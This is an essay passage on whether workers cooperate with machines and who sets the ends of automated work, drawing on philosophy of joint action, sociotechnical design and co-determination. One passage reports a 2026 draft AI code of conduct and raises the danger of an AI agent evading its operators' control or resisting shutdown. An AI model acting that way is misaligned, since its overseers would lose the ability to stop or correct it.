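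Suppose she drops a bolt and has to kneel to find it. The arm keeps holding the casing still, as it would have done anyway. An engineer could program it to hand her a spare, but that would help only with dropped bolts. A colleague holding the casing could help with problems nobody had foreseen. He might notice that she was sparing one wrist, for instance, and change sides. Meanwhile, she helps the arm all day by straightening casings it can't grip and wiping grease off its camera.

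So the worker and the arm have most of the responsiveness that Bratman describes but little of the commitment or support. He presents his 2022 account as one set of sufficient conditions for acting together, and allows that other mechanisms might also make it possible. A robot that doesn't meet these conditions might therefore still act jointly with a person. But anyone who says so has to explain why the arm's part in the work gives the worker the standing of a partner, since the usual explanation doesn't apply.

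### What engineers mean by cooperation

Engineers who speak of human-machine cooperation often mean something much less demanding. In *Towards a Multi-sector cooperation in Air-Traffic Control*, Guiost, Debernard and colleagues quote a 1996 definition by Jean-Michel Hoc, a French researcher on how people work with automation. Under Hoc's definition, two agents cooperate if each pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures, and if each tries to manage this interference to make their individual activities, or any common task, easier.

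The worker and the arm come close to satisfying this. Both need the space in front of the casing, and each gives way to the other. Interference can also be helpful. Hoc and his co-authors treat a car's driver and its automation as separate agents that may check each other's actions or get into conflict. They suggest that many of the psychological problems with automation in cars come from poor communication between the two.

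Bratman borrows an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert that shows the difference between the two concepts. Strangers who walk side by side along a crowded pavement without colliding are not walking together. They are still cooperating in Hoc's sense, because each manages the interference and a common task isn't required.

As Guiost and colleagues explain, the goals in Hoc's definition are those of a particular task, not those of the wider process. In Hubig's terms, the definition covers strategy and means but not ends. Hoc also remarked that its symmetry "can be only partly satisfied". An engineer has good reason to study whether the worker or the machine gives way when both are working above a pump casing, and can honestly call this "cooperation" for convenience. But if a firm uses the word in Hoc's sense and a worker reasonably takes it in Bratman's, she will think she has been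 told that the machine is her partner, when it only keeps out of her way.

### The case for teamwork

People who want automation to be a better team player start from the observation that somebody has to coordinate the machine's work with everyone else's, and that if the machine can't help, people have to do it all. Most of them don't claim that machines are like people. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues set out what would be needed in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They begin with the agreement that underlies joint activity among people, which is usually tacit. Partners rely on subtle signals to show that they are still keeping to it. To join in, a machine has to be predictable, let people redirect it, and make its condition and next steps plain. It also has to help work out goals when people's plans change.

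Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already named two basic requirements. People must be able to see what the machine is doing and what it will do next (observability). The arm could show this by projecting a patch of light onto the place where the casing will go. People must also be able to redirect the machine smoothly when they think they need to (directability), so the arm could let the worker push it aside and start with the cover. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, likewise argue that designers who want robots to be less like tools and more like teammates should focus on how people and robots depend on each other.

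These improvements do benefit the person. Bainbridge's operator had to check decisions she couldn't follow, and she wouldn't have to if the machine were observable and directable. A worker who can push the arm aside also has more to decide than one who has to take each bolt when it arrives.

*Human–AI collaboration* supports the idea that people care about this for its own sake. It reports on a decision-making game in which people played alongside different AI partners. A partner's productivity was a poor guide to whether people preferred it. They liked partners that were considerate of their intentions and left them something meaningful to contribute, and they minded falling behind the partner more than getting ahead of it. A firm that chose its robots by output alone might therefore choose ones that people dislike working with. But the players had no more say in the goal than the pump worker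 has, because the researchers had designed the task. A well-meaning firm could offer people a meaningful contribution to somebody else's purpose without answering the main objection, even if that contribution is worth having.

### The case against

Some doubts are about whether machines are able to cooperate. A good human teammate has a sense of how others see the situation and of her own place in the group. A robot that lacks this sense might let people down at the worst moment, and they might then refuse to treat it as a teammate. This doubt was stronger when machines could not discuss a plan in ordinary language. An AI agent that can explain what it is about to do, and ask whether that suits everyone, already does much of what Klein and colleagues wanted.

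People may be too ready to accept a machine as a teammate. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) varied whether 56 participants were supposed to share an identity with a computer and whether they were supposed to depend on it. Participants who were told that they and the computer were interdependent readily felt part of a team. Those computers had no commitments to anyone, so if an experimenter's statement can produce a feeling of teamwork with them, a worker's feeling that a robot arm is her partner is poor evidence that it is one.

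The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman would rather give people powerful tools that they control. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021) cites him in the debate over whether AI can be a teammate, and holds that people should control the machine and make the important decisions, whatever we call it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* summarises his framework for human-centred AI as calling for systems that are safe, reliable and trustworthy. A system can meet these requirements without anyone thinking of it as a colleague.

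Some evidence about performance supports this. Guiost and colleagues describe experiments by Mica Endsley and David Kaber, who tried different divisions of labour in a task modelled on air traffic control. Results were best when the person worked out the solution and the machine carried it out. When the two shared the decision, they did worse than when either decided alone. The work dates from 1999, and shared decisions might go better with a better machine. Still, sharing every decision equally doesn't always help the person or the passengers.

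A different criticism would apply even to a machine without these failings. *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a notice from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn, summarises a paper by Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson. They argue that people who speak of collaboration assume two parties of similar status, capable of comparable kinds of intention and responsibility. An AI system at work does not have that status. It may be largely independent in how it reaches its ends, but at least one human being always chooses those ends, and that person's interests may differ from those of whoever works with the machine. They call this heteronomy, which means being under a law that comes from someone else. Hubig's division between ends, strategy and means leads to the same conclusion.

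They also make the political argument that AI in the workplace is mainly "an extension of capital, not of labor". Most people's AI co-workers will belong to their employer. A human colleague who held the casing could join the worker in asking for a longer break, or warn her that the manager was timing them, whereas the manager uses the arm to time her. They suggest that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real peers and fake ones.

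Their claim that a human being always chooses the ends might fail for some future AI that chose its own, but it holds for the arm. The point about ownership also has exceptions, since a self-employed person can own her machine. Neither exception applies to the pump worker. Even if the arm were as clever as the best human assembler, it would still be working to an order the firm had placed, and she would still have had no say in it.

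### Who does the adapting

*Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists adaptation, along with agency and interaction, as one of the defining properties of systems in which people and AI work together. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, both adapt. The taller one takes the lower end and slows down when the other tires, and the other lifts her end over the banister. If one of them never adapted, the other would soon point it out.

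Suppose a robot arm holds each casing at a height that suits a person of average build. The worker is short, so she brings in a crate to stand on. Her left elbow sometimes brushes the arm, which then stops for half a minute, so she learns to work with the elbow pressed against her ribs. By the spring she does this without thinking, and her manager says that she and the arm work well together.

One argument is that the language of cooperation can hide instrumentalisation. Suppose a woman assembles pumps with a robot arm that can't adapt beyond its program. Teamwork requires both sides to adapt, but she has to make all the adjustments needed to keep production going. Calling this teamwork makes her adjustments look like her half of a fair exchange, though she gets nothing in return. It can also change how people hear her complaints. If she says the machine is the wrong height, someone may adjust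 it, but if she says she can't get along with her teammate, someone may wonder about her attitude instead.

The philosophy of joint action helps explain how this happens. According to the Encyclopedia, partners treat each other's plans as constraints on their own, much as they treat plans they made themselves. If you and I are painting a house and you have planned on green, I ought not simply to buy purple. This is reasonable between people because you ought to take account of my plans too, and I can try to talk you out of green. If the worker treats the arm as a partner in the same way, the turning time that an engineer typed in two years ago gains the authority of a colleague's plan, even though the engineer isn't there to be talked out of it.

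A violinist adapts to an instrument without being wronged, so the crate and the elbow do not by themselves prove that the firm is using the worker merely as a means. Critics charge that the word "team" hides who is adapting and for whose benefit, and a firm could escape that charge by using a plainer word. Evidence that workers complain less about a machine when managers describe it as a colleague would also help the critics. The 1996 experiment comes close to providing this, but its participants did not risk losing wages or getting sore elbows.

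Machines can sometimes adapt to people, too. In their introduction, Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić report that company representatives expected smart robots in assembly to have only limited success with varied parts, flexible materials and reaching into a box of loose components. That was in 2019, and such limits change. Guiost and colleagues describe how engineers changed one deliberately. Their laboratory had tested a support tool for air traffic controllers, who sometimes struggled to keep aircraft apart because their strategies clashed with the ones the tool proposed. The laboratory then built an assistant called STAR that has no strategy of its own. Controllers mark on a shared screen which aircraft are in conflict and how they want to separate them. STAR works out the flight paths, and a controller decides whether to let it send the instructions. In trials with twice the real traffic,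 the conflict alarm never went off. The engineers were assessing their own system, but it clearly adapted to controllers more than the earlier tool did.

A machine may adapt to its user for someone else's benefit, though. An arm that learned the worker's habits could lower the casing to her height and leave room for her elbow. It could also learn that she is fastest between nine and eleven, and turn the casings a little sooner during those hours. By the usual measures, it would be adapting to her very well. But unlike the controllers' assistant, which adapts to what the controllers are trying to do, the arm would be adapting to how much work the firm can get from her.

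### A machine that shares nothing

A defender of the machine can give up the claim that it is a partner and still reasonably reply that it need not share anyone's ends, as long as it reliably serves those of the person who works with it.

Suppose a woman buys an identical arm second-hand and uses it in her garage to build pumps of her own design. It is no more committed to her than the factory's arm is to the worker there. It doesn't help when she drops a bolt, and on some days she too keeps her elbow in. But she can change the height when it annoys her, and if she decides to make garden furniture instead, she can use the arm to hold chair legs. She would gain nothing if the arm cared about pumps, and it might then get in her way when she switched to furniture. She mostly needs what Shneiderman asks for, a tool that works and does what she tells it to.

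The reply succeeds for her, and it shows that cooperation is the wrong test of whether someone is being used. She has no partner but isn't being used, while Bratman's coerced traveller may be used by a partner. For the factory worker, whether the reply succeeds depends on whose ends the defender has in mind. The arm serves one of hers, since she would like to protect her back and it lifts twelve kilograms some three hundred times a day. Critics of automation should not dismiss that real benefit. But the firm decided what the arm is for, and the arm serves the worker only where her ends happen to fit that purpose.

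If the worker has a partner at all, it is more likely to be someone at the firm than the robot arm. The engineers could change the turning time when she tells them that it hurts her wrist, and the managers could want to know why she thinks the new seals will leak. They can form intentions and help with unforeseen problems, so they are able to meet Bratman's conditions, but their power over her makes this harder. Bratman sets aside institutions with structures of authority to keep his examples simple, whereas in a factory one partner can usually dismiss the other. Not everyone in a large plant is likely to be committed to what it makes, either. Still, managers can revise their plans because of hers, which even the most sophisticated arm can't do because the plans aren't its own.

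## Designs that leave the choice of ends with people

Managers who are willing to change a plan because of what workers tell them still have to decide how much of it the workers may change themselves. The people who design and install machines make the same decision, often without noticing. Some of the earliest research on this decision comes from British coal mines, where cutting machines and conveyors had replaced hand tools.

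### Control of the whole task

Before mechanisation, two or three miners usually worked a short stretch of coal together. They chose their own workmates, made their own contract with the colliery, and did everything from hewing the coal to loading it. They could slow down when the rock was bad or one of them was getting old. Eric Trist, a psychologist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, call this "responsible autonomy" in *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951).

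The longwall method put a conveyor along a coal face up to 200 yards long. About forty men worked the face in a cycle of three shifts. The first shift cut the coal, the second moved the conveyor forward, and the third shovelled the coal onto it. Each man had a single task with its own rate of pay. If the cutters did their work badly, the shovellers found out hours later, after the cutters had gone home. Trist and Bamforth describe miners who blamed the other shifts, looked after themselves in ways that hurt their workmates, and stayed away from work. Output settled at a low level that everyone came to accept.

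Both the machinery and the way the work was divided contributed to this. Conditions underground change constantly, so somebody has to keep adjusting the plan. The old teams could do so because they controlled the whole job. The longwall miners each controlled only a part of it, and the managers who were supposed to coordinate them were not at the coalface. Trist and his colleagues concluded that designers should plan the machinery and the organisation of work together, because the same machines allow more than one way of working. This approach became known as sociotechnical design.

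A later study, *Organizational Choice* (Trist et al., 1963), supported this by comparing two longwall teams with similar coal and equipment. One team worked conventionally. In the other, the men divided the tasks and shifts among themselves, and each shift carried on from wherever the last had stopped. The self-organising team lost about 8% of its shifts to absence, compared with 20% in the conventional team, and produced 95% of what the coal face could yield, compared with 78%. But its members also shared a single pay packet, so control over the task may not explain the whole difference.

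Group control mainly improves the answer to the last of the four questions about who sets the ends, namely what is left for people to decide. It also makes refusal a little easier, since a miner with a bad shoulder could swap tasks with a workmate. But the miners had no more say than before in how much coal the country needed or which pits would close.

### Programming at the lathe

Numerical control created the same problem in machine shops that the longwall method had created in coal mines. A numerically controlled lathe cuts metal by following a coded program. In many firms, specialists wrote the programs in an office, while the machinist, who might have spent years learning how different metals behave, loaded the lathe and watched it.

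Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, thought engineers had chosen this arrangement and could choose another. In the 1980s he and his colleagues worked on a system in which the machinist wrote the program at the lathe. She would decide how to cut the part, test the program on the first piece and correct what went wrong, while the computer did the calculations. Mike Cooley, a design engineer who promoted the same approach in *Architect or Bee?* (1980), wanted computers to build on people's skills instead of making those skills unnecessary.

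Rosenbrock also described a highly automated light-bulb factory where a woman with tweezers fed a small piece of wire into a machine every few seconds. He said engineers would be embarrassed to use so little of an expensive robot's abilities and would redesign the process to use it better, but it didn't occur to them to do the same for her. This is a complaint about waste, and a firm could address it by giving her harder work. She might still be a means, just more fully used, so making better use of people's abilities does not by itself answer the objection.

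The machinist at Rosenbrock's lathe gets back what Hubig calls strategy and operative means, but she still cuts whatever part the firm has sold. Cooley had tried to change that as well. Faced with job losses, he and other trade unionists at the arms and aircraft supplier Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan in 1976 for about 150 products, including heat pumps and kidney machines, that the workforce could make and that they thought people needed. The company rejected the plan. The workers had the skill to propose other ends and had done the engineering, but they could not make the managers adopt those ends.

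### A channel to the developers

A machinist can see what her lathe is doing, but this is harder with software that learns from its users. In Hubig's explanation, people normally act on what they expect of each other and what they think the other expects of them, and they can talk when these expectations don't match. A learning system reduces its users to types based on their habits. The users cannot tell which type it has put them in, and often the developers can't either.

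Hubig's remedy is "parallel communication", which runs alongside ordinary use of the system. Alpsancar explains in Andreas and colleagues' collection that it needs two channels. Developers and users use the first to discuss the system's limits and negotiate when users should be able to intervene, for instance in an emergency or when its behaviour puzzles them. In the second, the system shows a user on demand what state it is in, how it arrived at a piece of information and what she can do about it.

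Suppose a home-care agency uses software to plan its nurses' rounds, and one morning it moves a diabetic patient's visit from eight o'clock to ten. The nurse learns through the second channel that the software made the change to save eleven minutes of driving and that she may reverse it, which she does. When the same thing happens a week later, she uses the first channel to tell the developers that some visits have to come before breakfast, and they add a rule. A help button would have helped her on the first morning, but the software would have kept moving the visit to ten.

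In his own chapter in Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's collection, Hubig goes further. He wants people who work with such systems to be able to discuss why the systems have the strategic design they do, how they are likely to develop and what place the workers will have in that development. So the nurse might also ask whether the agency plans to shorten every visit next year. She would then at least know what end her work serves. Such a discussion would also have helped the data worker Katya, who never learned whose AI she was training.

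However, users can be informed about a system without having any say in what it does. Hubig says the channels should let users accept or reject what a system does, but an agency could explain everything honestly and then do as it had planned. The word "negotiate" also implies that the developers have something to lose if the talks fail. The customer is usually the nurse's employer, and developers who have to choose between the nurse and the employer will listen to the employer.

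### Technology that leaves room

Norbert Huchler, a sociologist of work in Munich, distinguishes two ways a machine can adapt to its surroundings. Assimilating technology translates whatever it can into its own formal terms and leaves out the rest. Complementary technology allows for what it cannot translate by handing control to a person when her abilities suit the situation better and taking it back afterwards.

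He gives the example of data glasses, which display information in front of a worker's eyes. One factory might use them to dictate each movement of an assembly job and check that the worker has made it. Another might use the same glasses but let the worker decide how often they check her work for mistakes and request information when she needs it, with none of this affecting her performance rating.

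Assimilation can also spread to people. Huchler mentions trials, in job interviews and classrooms, of software that reads emotions from faces and voices. He expects that if such software judged people, consultants would coach applicants to make the expressions it recognises and pupils would learn to fake attention. He doubts that making machines more human-like would help. A transport robot that always stops when someone comes near is easier to work beside than one that tries to predict where they are going, because people can learn a simple rule.

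Dividing work between people and machines can make people's jobs worse even when everybody means well. In Huchler's account of health insurers, software might handle up to 80% of claims unaided and pass the rest to staff. Clerks would then get only complicated or contentious cases. They would have more to decide than before, without the easy claims that used to give them a rest. Giving people more decisions is therefore not always an improvement, and a good design would also let clerks control how many hard cases they take in a row.

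In *Transhumanismus oder Humanisierung?*, Huchler (2016) asks software developers to keep data for running a process separate from data for judging people. This would help the picker at a robot station more than most changes to the robot. The warehouse needs a record that an item has left the shelf, but her manager doesn't need to know that she took forty seconds over it. If the software never calculated her rate, she could vary her pace as pickers with carts do. It would be easier for her to refuse a particular demand, though not the job's purpose.

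Huchler also gives a practical rather than ethical reason for keeping people involved. He argues that experienced workers rely on knowledge they cannot put into words. Chemical plant operators told researchers they could sense the state of the plant from smells, sounds and slight changes of colour. He says no one can fully digitise such knowledge, so firms will continue to need the people who have it.

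This argument may persuade a manager, but it is risky to rely on, because learning systems have since taken over much work that seemed to require intuition. If a firm leaves choices with its workers only because machines choose badly, it has no reason to continue once they choose well. An objector would say that the firm owed workers those choices anyway. The reason to tell a nurse what her work is for, and to listen when she disagrees, does not depend on whether she plans a better round than the software.

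### Designing for autonomy

Engineers who accept such a reason still have to turn it into specifications. Van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology set out a method for this in *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025). Designers find out whom a system will affect and what those people value, translate the values into requirements, look for conflicts among the requirements, test a prototype, and monitor the system after launch for unexpected effects.

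Autonomy is hard to design for because it can mean several things. The Delft paper separates *agency* (control over one's own actions), *freedom* (choice without outside interference) and *responsibility* (being able to give reasons for one's choices). It finds that designers pay most attention to agency, which may explain why so many designs give people more control over how to pursue a goal but so few let them choose the goal.

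One of the contributors, Kars Alfrink, proposes seven principles for AI. Three concern the design process. Designers should consider how AI is changing the idea of autonomy, examine what particular systems do to people in practice, and make room for those affected to negotiate what they expect. The other four concern the finished system. People should be able to override it and find out how it works, its interface should not manipulate them, and it should support collective as well as individual autonomy. Support for collective autonomy is an unusual requirement, and it matters at work because couriers who might lose orders by turning off a tracking feature alone can bargain if a hundred of them do it together.

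The paper also includes an example of design that goes wrong. Víctor Muñoz Sanz describes automated greenhouses where workers wear devices that record what they do and performance rankings encourage them to compete. He connects this with the sociologist Michael Burawoy's view that managers secure workers' consent by giving them an "illusion of choice" within tight limits. A tomato picker might choose her own target, her avatar and the colour of her display. This would give her more choices than before, but none would affect anything the firm cared about. One can test whether a choice is real by asking what the firm would lose if she chose differently.

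In the same paper, Tina Comes writes about drones that deliver aid after disasters. She thinks the communities concerned should have a say in when, where and how aid organisations use them, which comes closer to letting people choose the ends. Being able to refuse a technology before it arrives gives people an influence that an override button does not.

AI companies have begun to write rules on human control into the specifications for their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version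 to guide development from 2027.

Such rules address a danger that earlier designers did not face, because a machine such as a lathe cannot try to evade its operator's control. If an AI agent runs a depot, it is important that somebody can stop it. But human control may mean control by the depot's manager. A model that always obeyed him could shorten the breaks as soon as he asked, and the worker at the conveyor would be no freer than under a foreman. The draft helps her only if the people with authority over the model include her or answer to her.

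### What control does for people

Psychologists have studied control at work for decades, mostly workers' control over how, when and in what order they do a task, which is the kind sociotechnical designers wanted to give back to them. Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features*, combined the results of 259 studies covering more than 200,000 people. Those with more autonomy were considerably more satisfied with their jobs. They also performed better on average, but that relationship was much weaker, and part of it may exist because managers give good workers more freedom.

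Parker and Grote (2022), in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond*, apply this research to digital technology. They argue that the same technology can increase or reduce people's control, their use of skills, the feedback they get and their contact with others, depending on how an organisation introduces it. They recommend that firms consider job design while they are still choosing the technology, and that engineers and managers learn about work design, instead of leaving employees to adapt through training. In most of this research, control covers what Hubig would call strategy and means, but not the purpose.

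A further problem is that generative AI can take over the parts of a task that people enjoy. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did short professional tasks, such as writing a post or an email, or coming up with ideas. Some did the first task with an AI model and then a different task alone, while others did both without AI.

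The people who used AI did better on the first task, but the advantage disappeared when they did the second task alone. On average, their reported intrinsic motivation (wanting to do the work for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, while the people who never used AI stayed about the same. Yet those who had used AI felt more in control once they worked alone again.

So a person can regain control of the work and want to do it less. A designer who lets the AI write a report and returns the last section to an employee may satisfy a rule about human control but give her little that she wants to do. The experiments were short and used tasks set by the researchers, so they cannot show the effects of years of such work, or how people would respond if they had chosen the purpose themselves. For example, someone writing to a council to save her local library may not mind that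 an AI drafted the dull paragraphs.

### Whether it costs output

Employers can object that miners who set their own pace may work slowly, and that nurses have less time for patients when they spend hours talking to developers. A firm that adopts such designs when its competitors don't may also lose so much business that its workers lose their jobs, and with them the choices the designs gave them.

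The evidence on output is mixed but does not show that output generally falls. Wall, Kemp and colleagues (1986), in *Outcomes of Autonomous Workgroups*, followed a British confectionery company that let groups of production workers run their own day-to-day work. The workers found the job itself more satisfying, and the effect lasted. They did not work harder or better, but the company saved money because it needed fewer supervisors.

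A second study by Wall and others, *Advanced Manufacturing Technology, Work Design, and Performance* (1990), helps explain why results differ. A manufacturer allowed the operators of computer-controlled machines to deal with faults that they had previously left to specialists. Output improved on the machines that went wrong in unpredictable ways, but there was little for the operators' judgement to improve on the more predictable ones. The coal face was a highly unpredictable workplace, so the striking results from the mines may not carry over to a well-run parcel depot.

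Giving people control will therefore sometimes mean giving up something else. Under the Delft method, a designer can handle such a conflict by looking for a new solution that avoids it, or by setting a minimum for each value and rejecting any design that falls below one. Minimums answer the objection better than a single combined score, in which enough extra parcels would eventually justify removing the worker's last choices. But a firm that sets the minimums alone can lower them in a bad year.

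Speed can matter more in an ambulance service than in parcel delivery, so the service may reasonably insist that software choose the crew and the route. A paramedic who accepts this for the patients' sake is still pursuing her own end. She could also take part in a monthly review of how the software makes these choices.

### Who can change the end

All these designs can leave the employer free to set the purpose of the work. A call centre that sells worthless insurance could use a perfectly complementary system, with both of Hubig's channels and an override for every decision. Its staff could decide much about how to sell the insurance, but not whether to sell it. To have a say in that purpose, people need some power over the organisation itself.

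German law gives employees a little say through co-determination, their right to take part in some of their employer's decisions. In workplaces with an elected works council, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor how people behave or perform. If they cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council could therefore insist that a warehouse separate process data from performance data, as Huchler recommends. Huchler warns, however, that firms now develop and introduce software so quickly and inconspicuously that co-determination cannot correct it afterwards. He wants employees to take part while developers are still designing the software.

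Works councils have little say in what a company makes. Employees have more say through supervisory boards, which appoint and oversee top managers. In most German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives hold half the seats, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, has a second vote to break ties. The workers' representatives can question and delay a decision to stop making kidney machines, but they cannot prevent it if the shareholders' side is united.

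Fears about the cost of such rights seem exaggerated. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a German reform that exempted stock corporations founded after August 1994 from reserving a third of board seats for workers, while most older ones still had to. They found no effect on wages, and if anything the companies with worker representatives invested more. This can reassure employers, but an objector may suspect that the representatives cost companies little because a third of the seats gives workers little influence.

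Ownership gives people more say over ends. Suppose the courier and twenty others form a cooperative and run their own delivery service. They can decide that an ill customer gets dinner before an impatient one, and have the software changed to allow it. Each of them has helped to set the end, and even a courier who loses the vote has been heard and can try again. But the cooperative has to cover its costs, and if customers leave for a faster service, the members may end up voting for the rules they left behind. A member with one vote in twenty-one has a real share in the decision, but in a cooperative of thirty thousand, membership may feel much like having an employer. Non-voting shares would give the courier part of the profit but no say in the purpose.

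A right to refuse protects the person who is outvoted. But refusing the purpose of one's work usually means resigning, so the protection depends on the worker's savings and other prospects. Hubig suggests better basic income support, which would give people some independence and time to adapt when their work changes. This would help the picker and the courier in a way no interface could, whatever machines they work with.

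The law can also let people refuse to work towards an end without losing their jobs. Since 1967, doctors and nurses in Britain have been able to refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in abortions, except in emergencies. Hospitals still provide abortions because they can usually ask somebody else. An engineer who did not want to work on a gambling feature could have a similar right, and a large firm could generally find a colleague who didn't mind. A firm of three might not be able to, and a lifeboat crew could not operate if half its members were free to refuse on the way to a rescue. The right would also be useless to the man who tests the puzzle game at home unless the new owner had to tell him what the game was now for.
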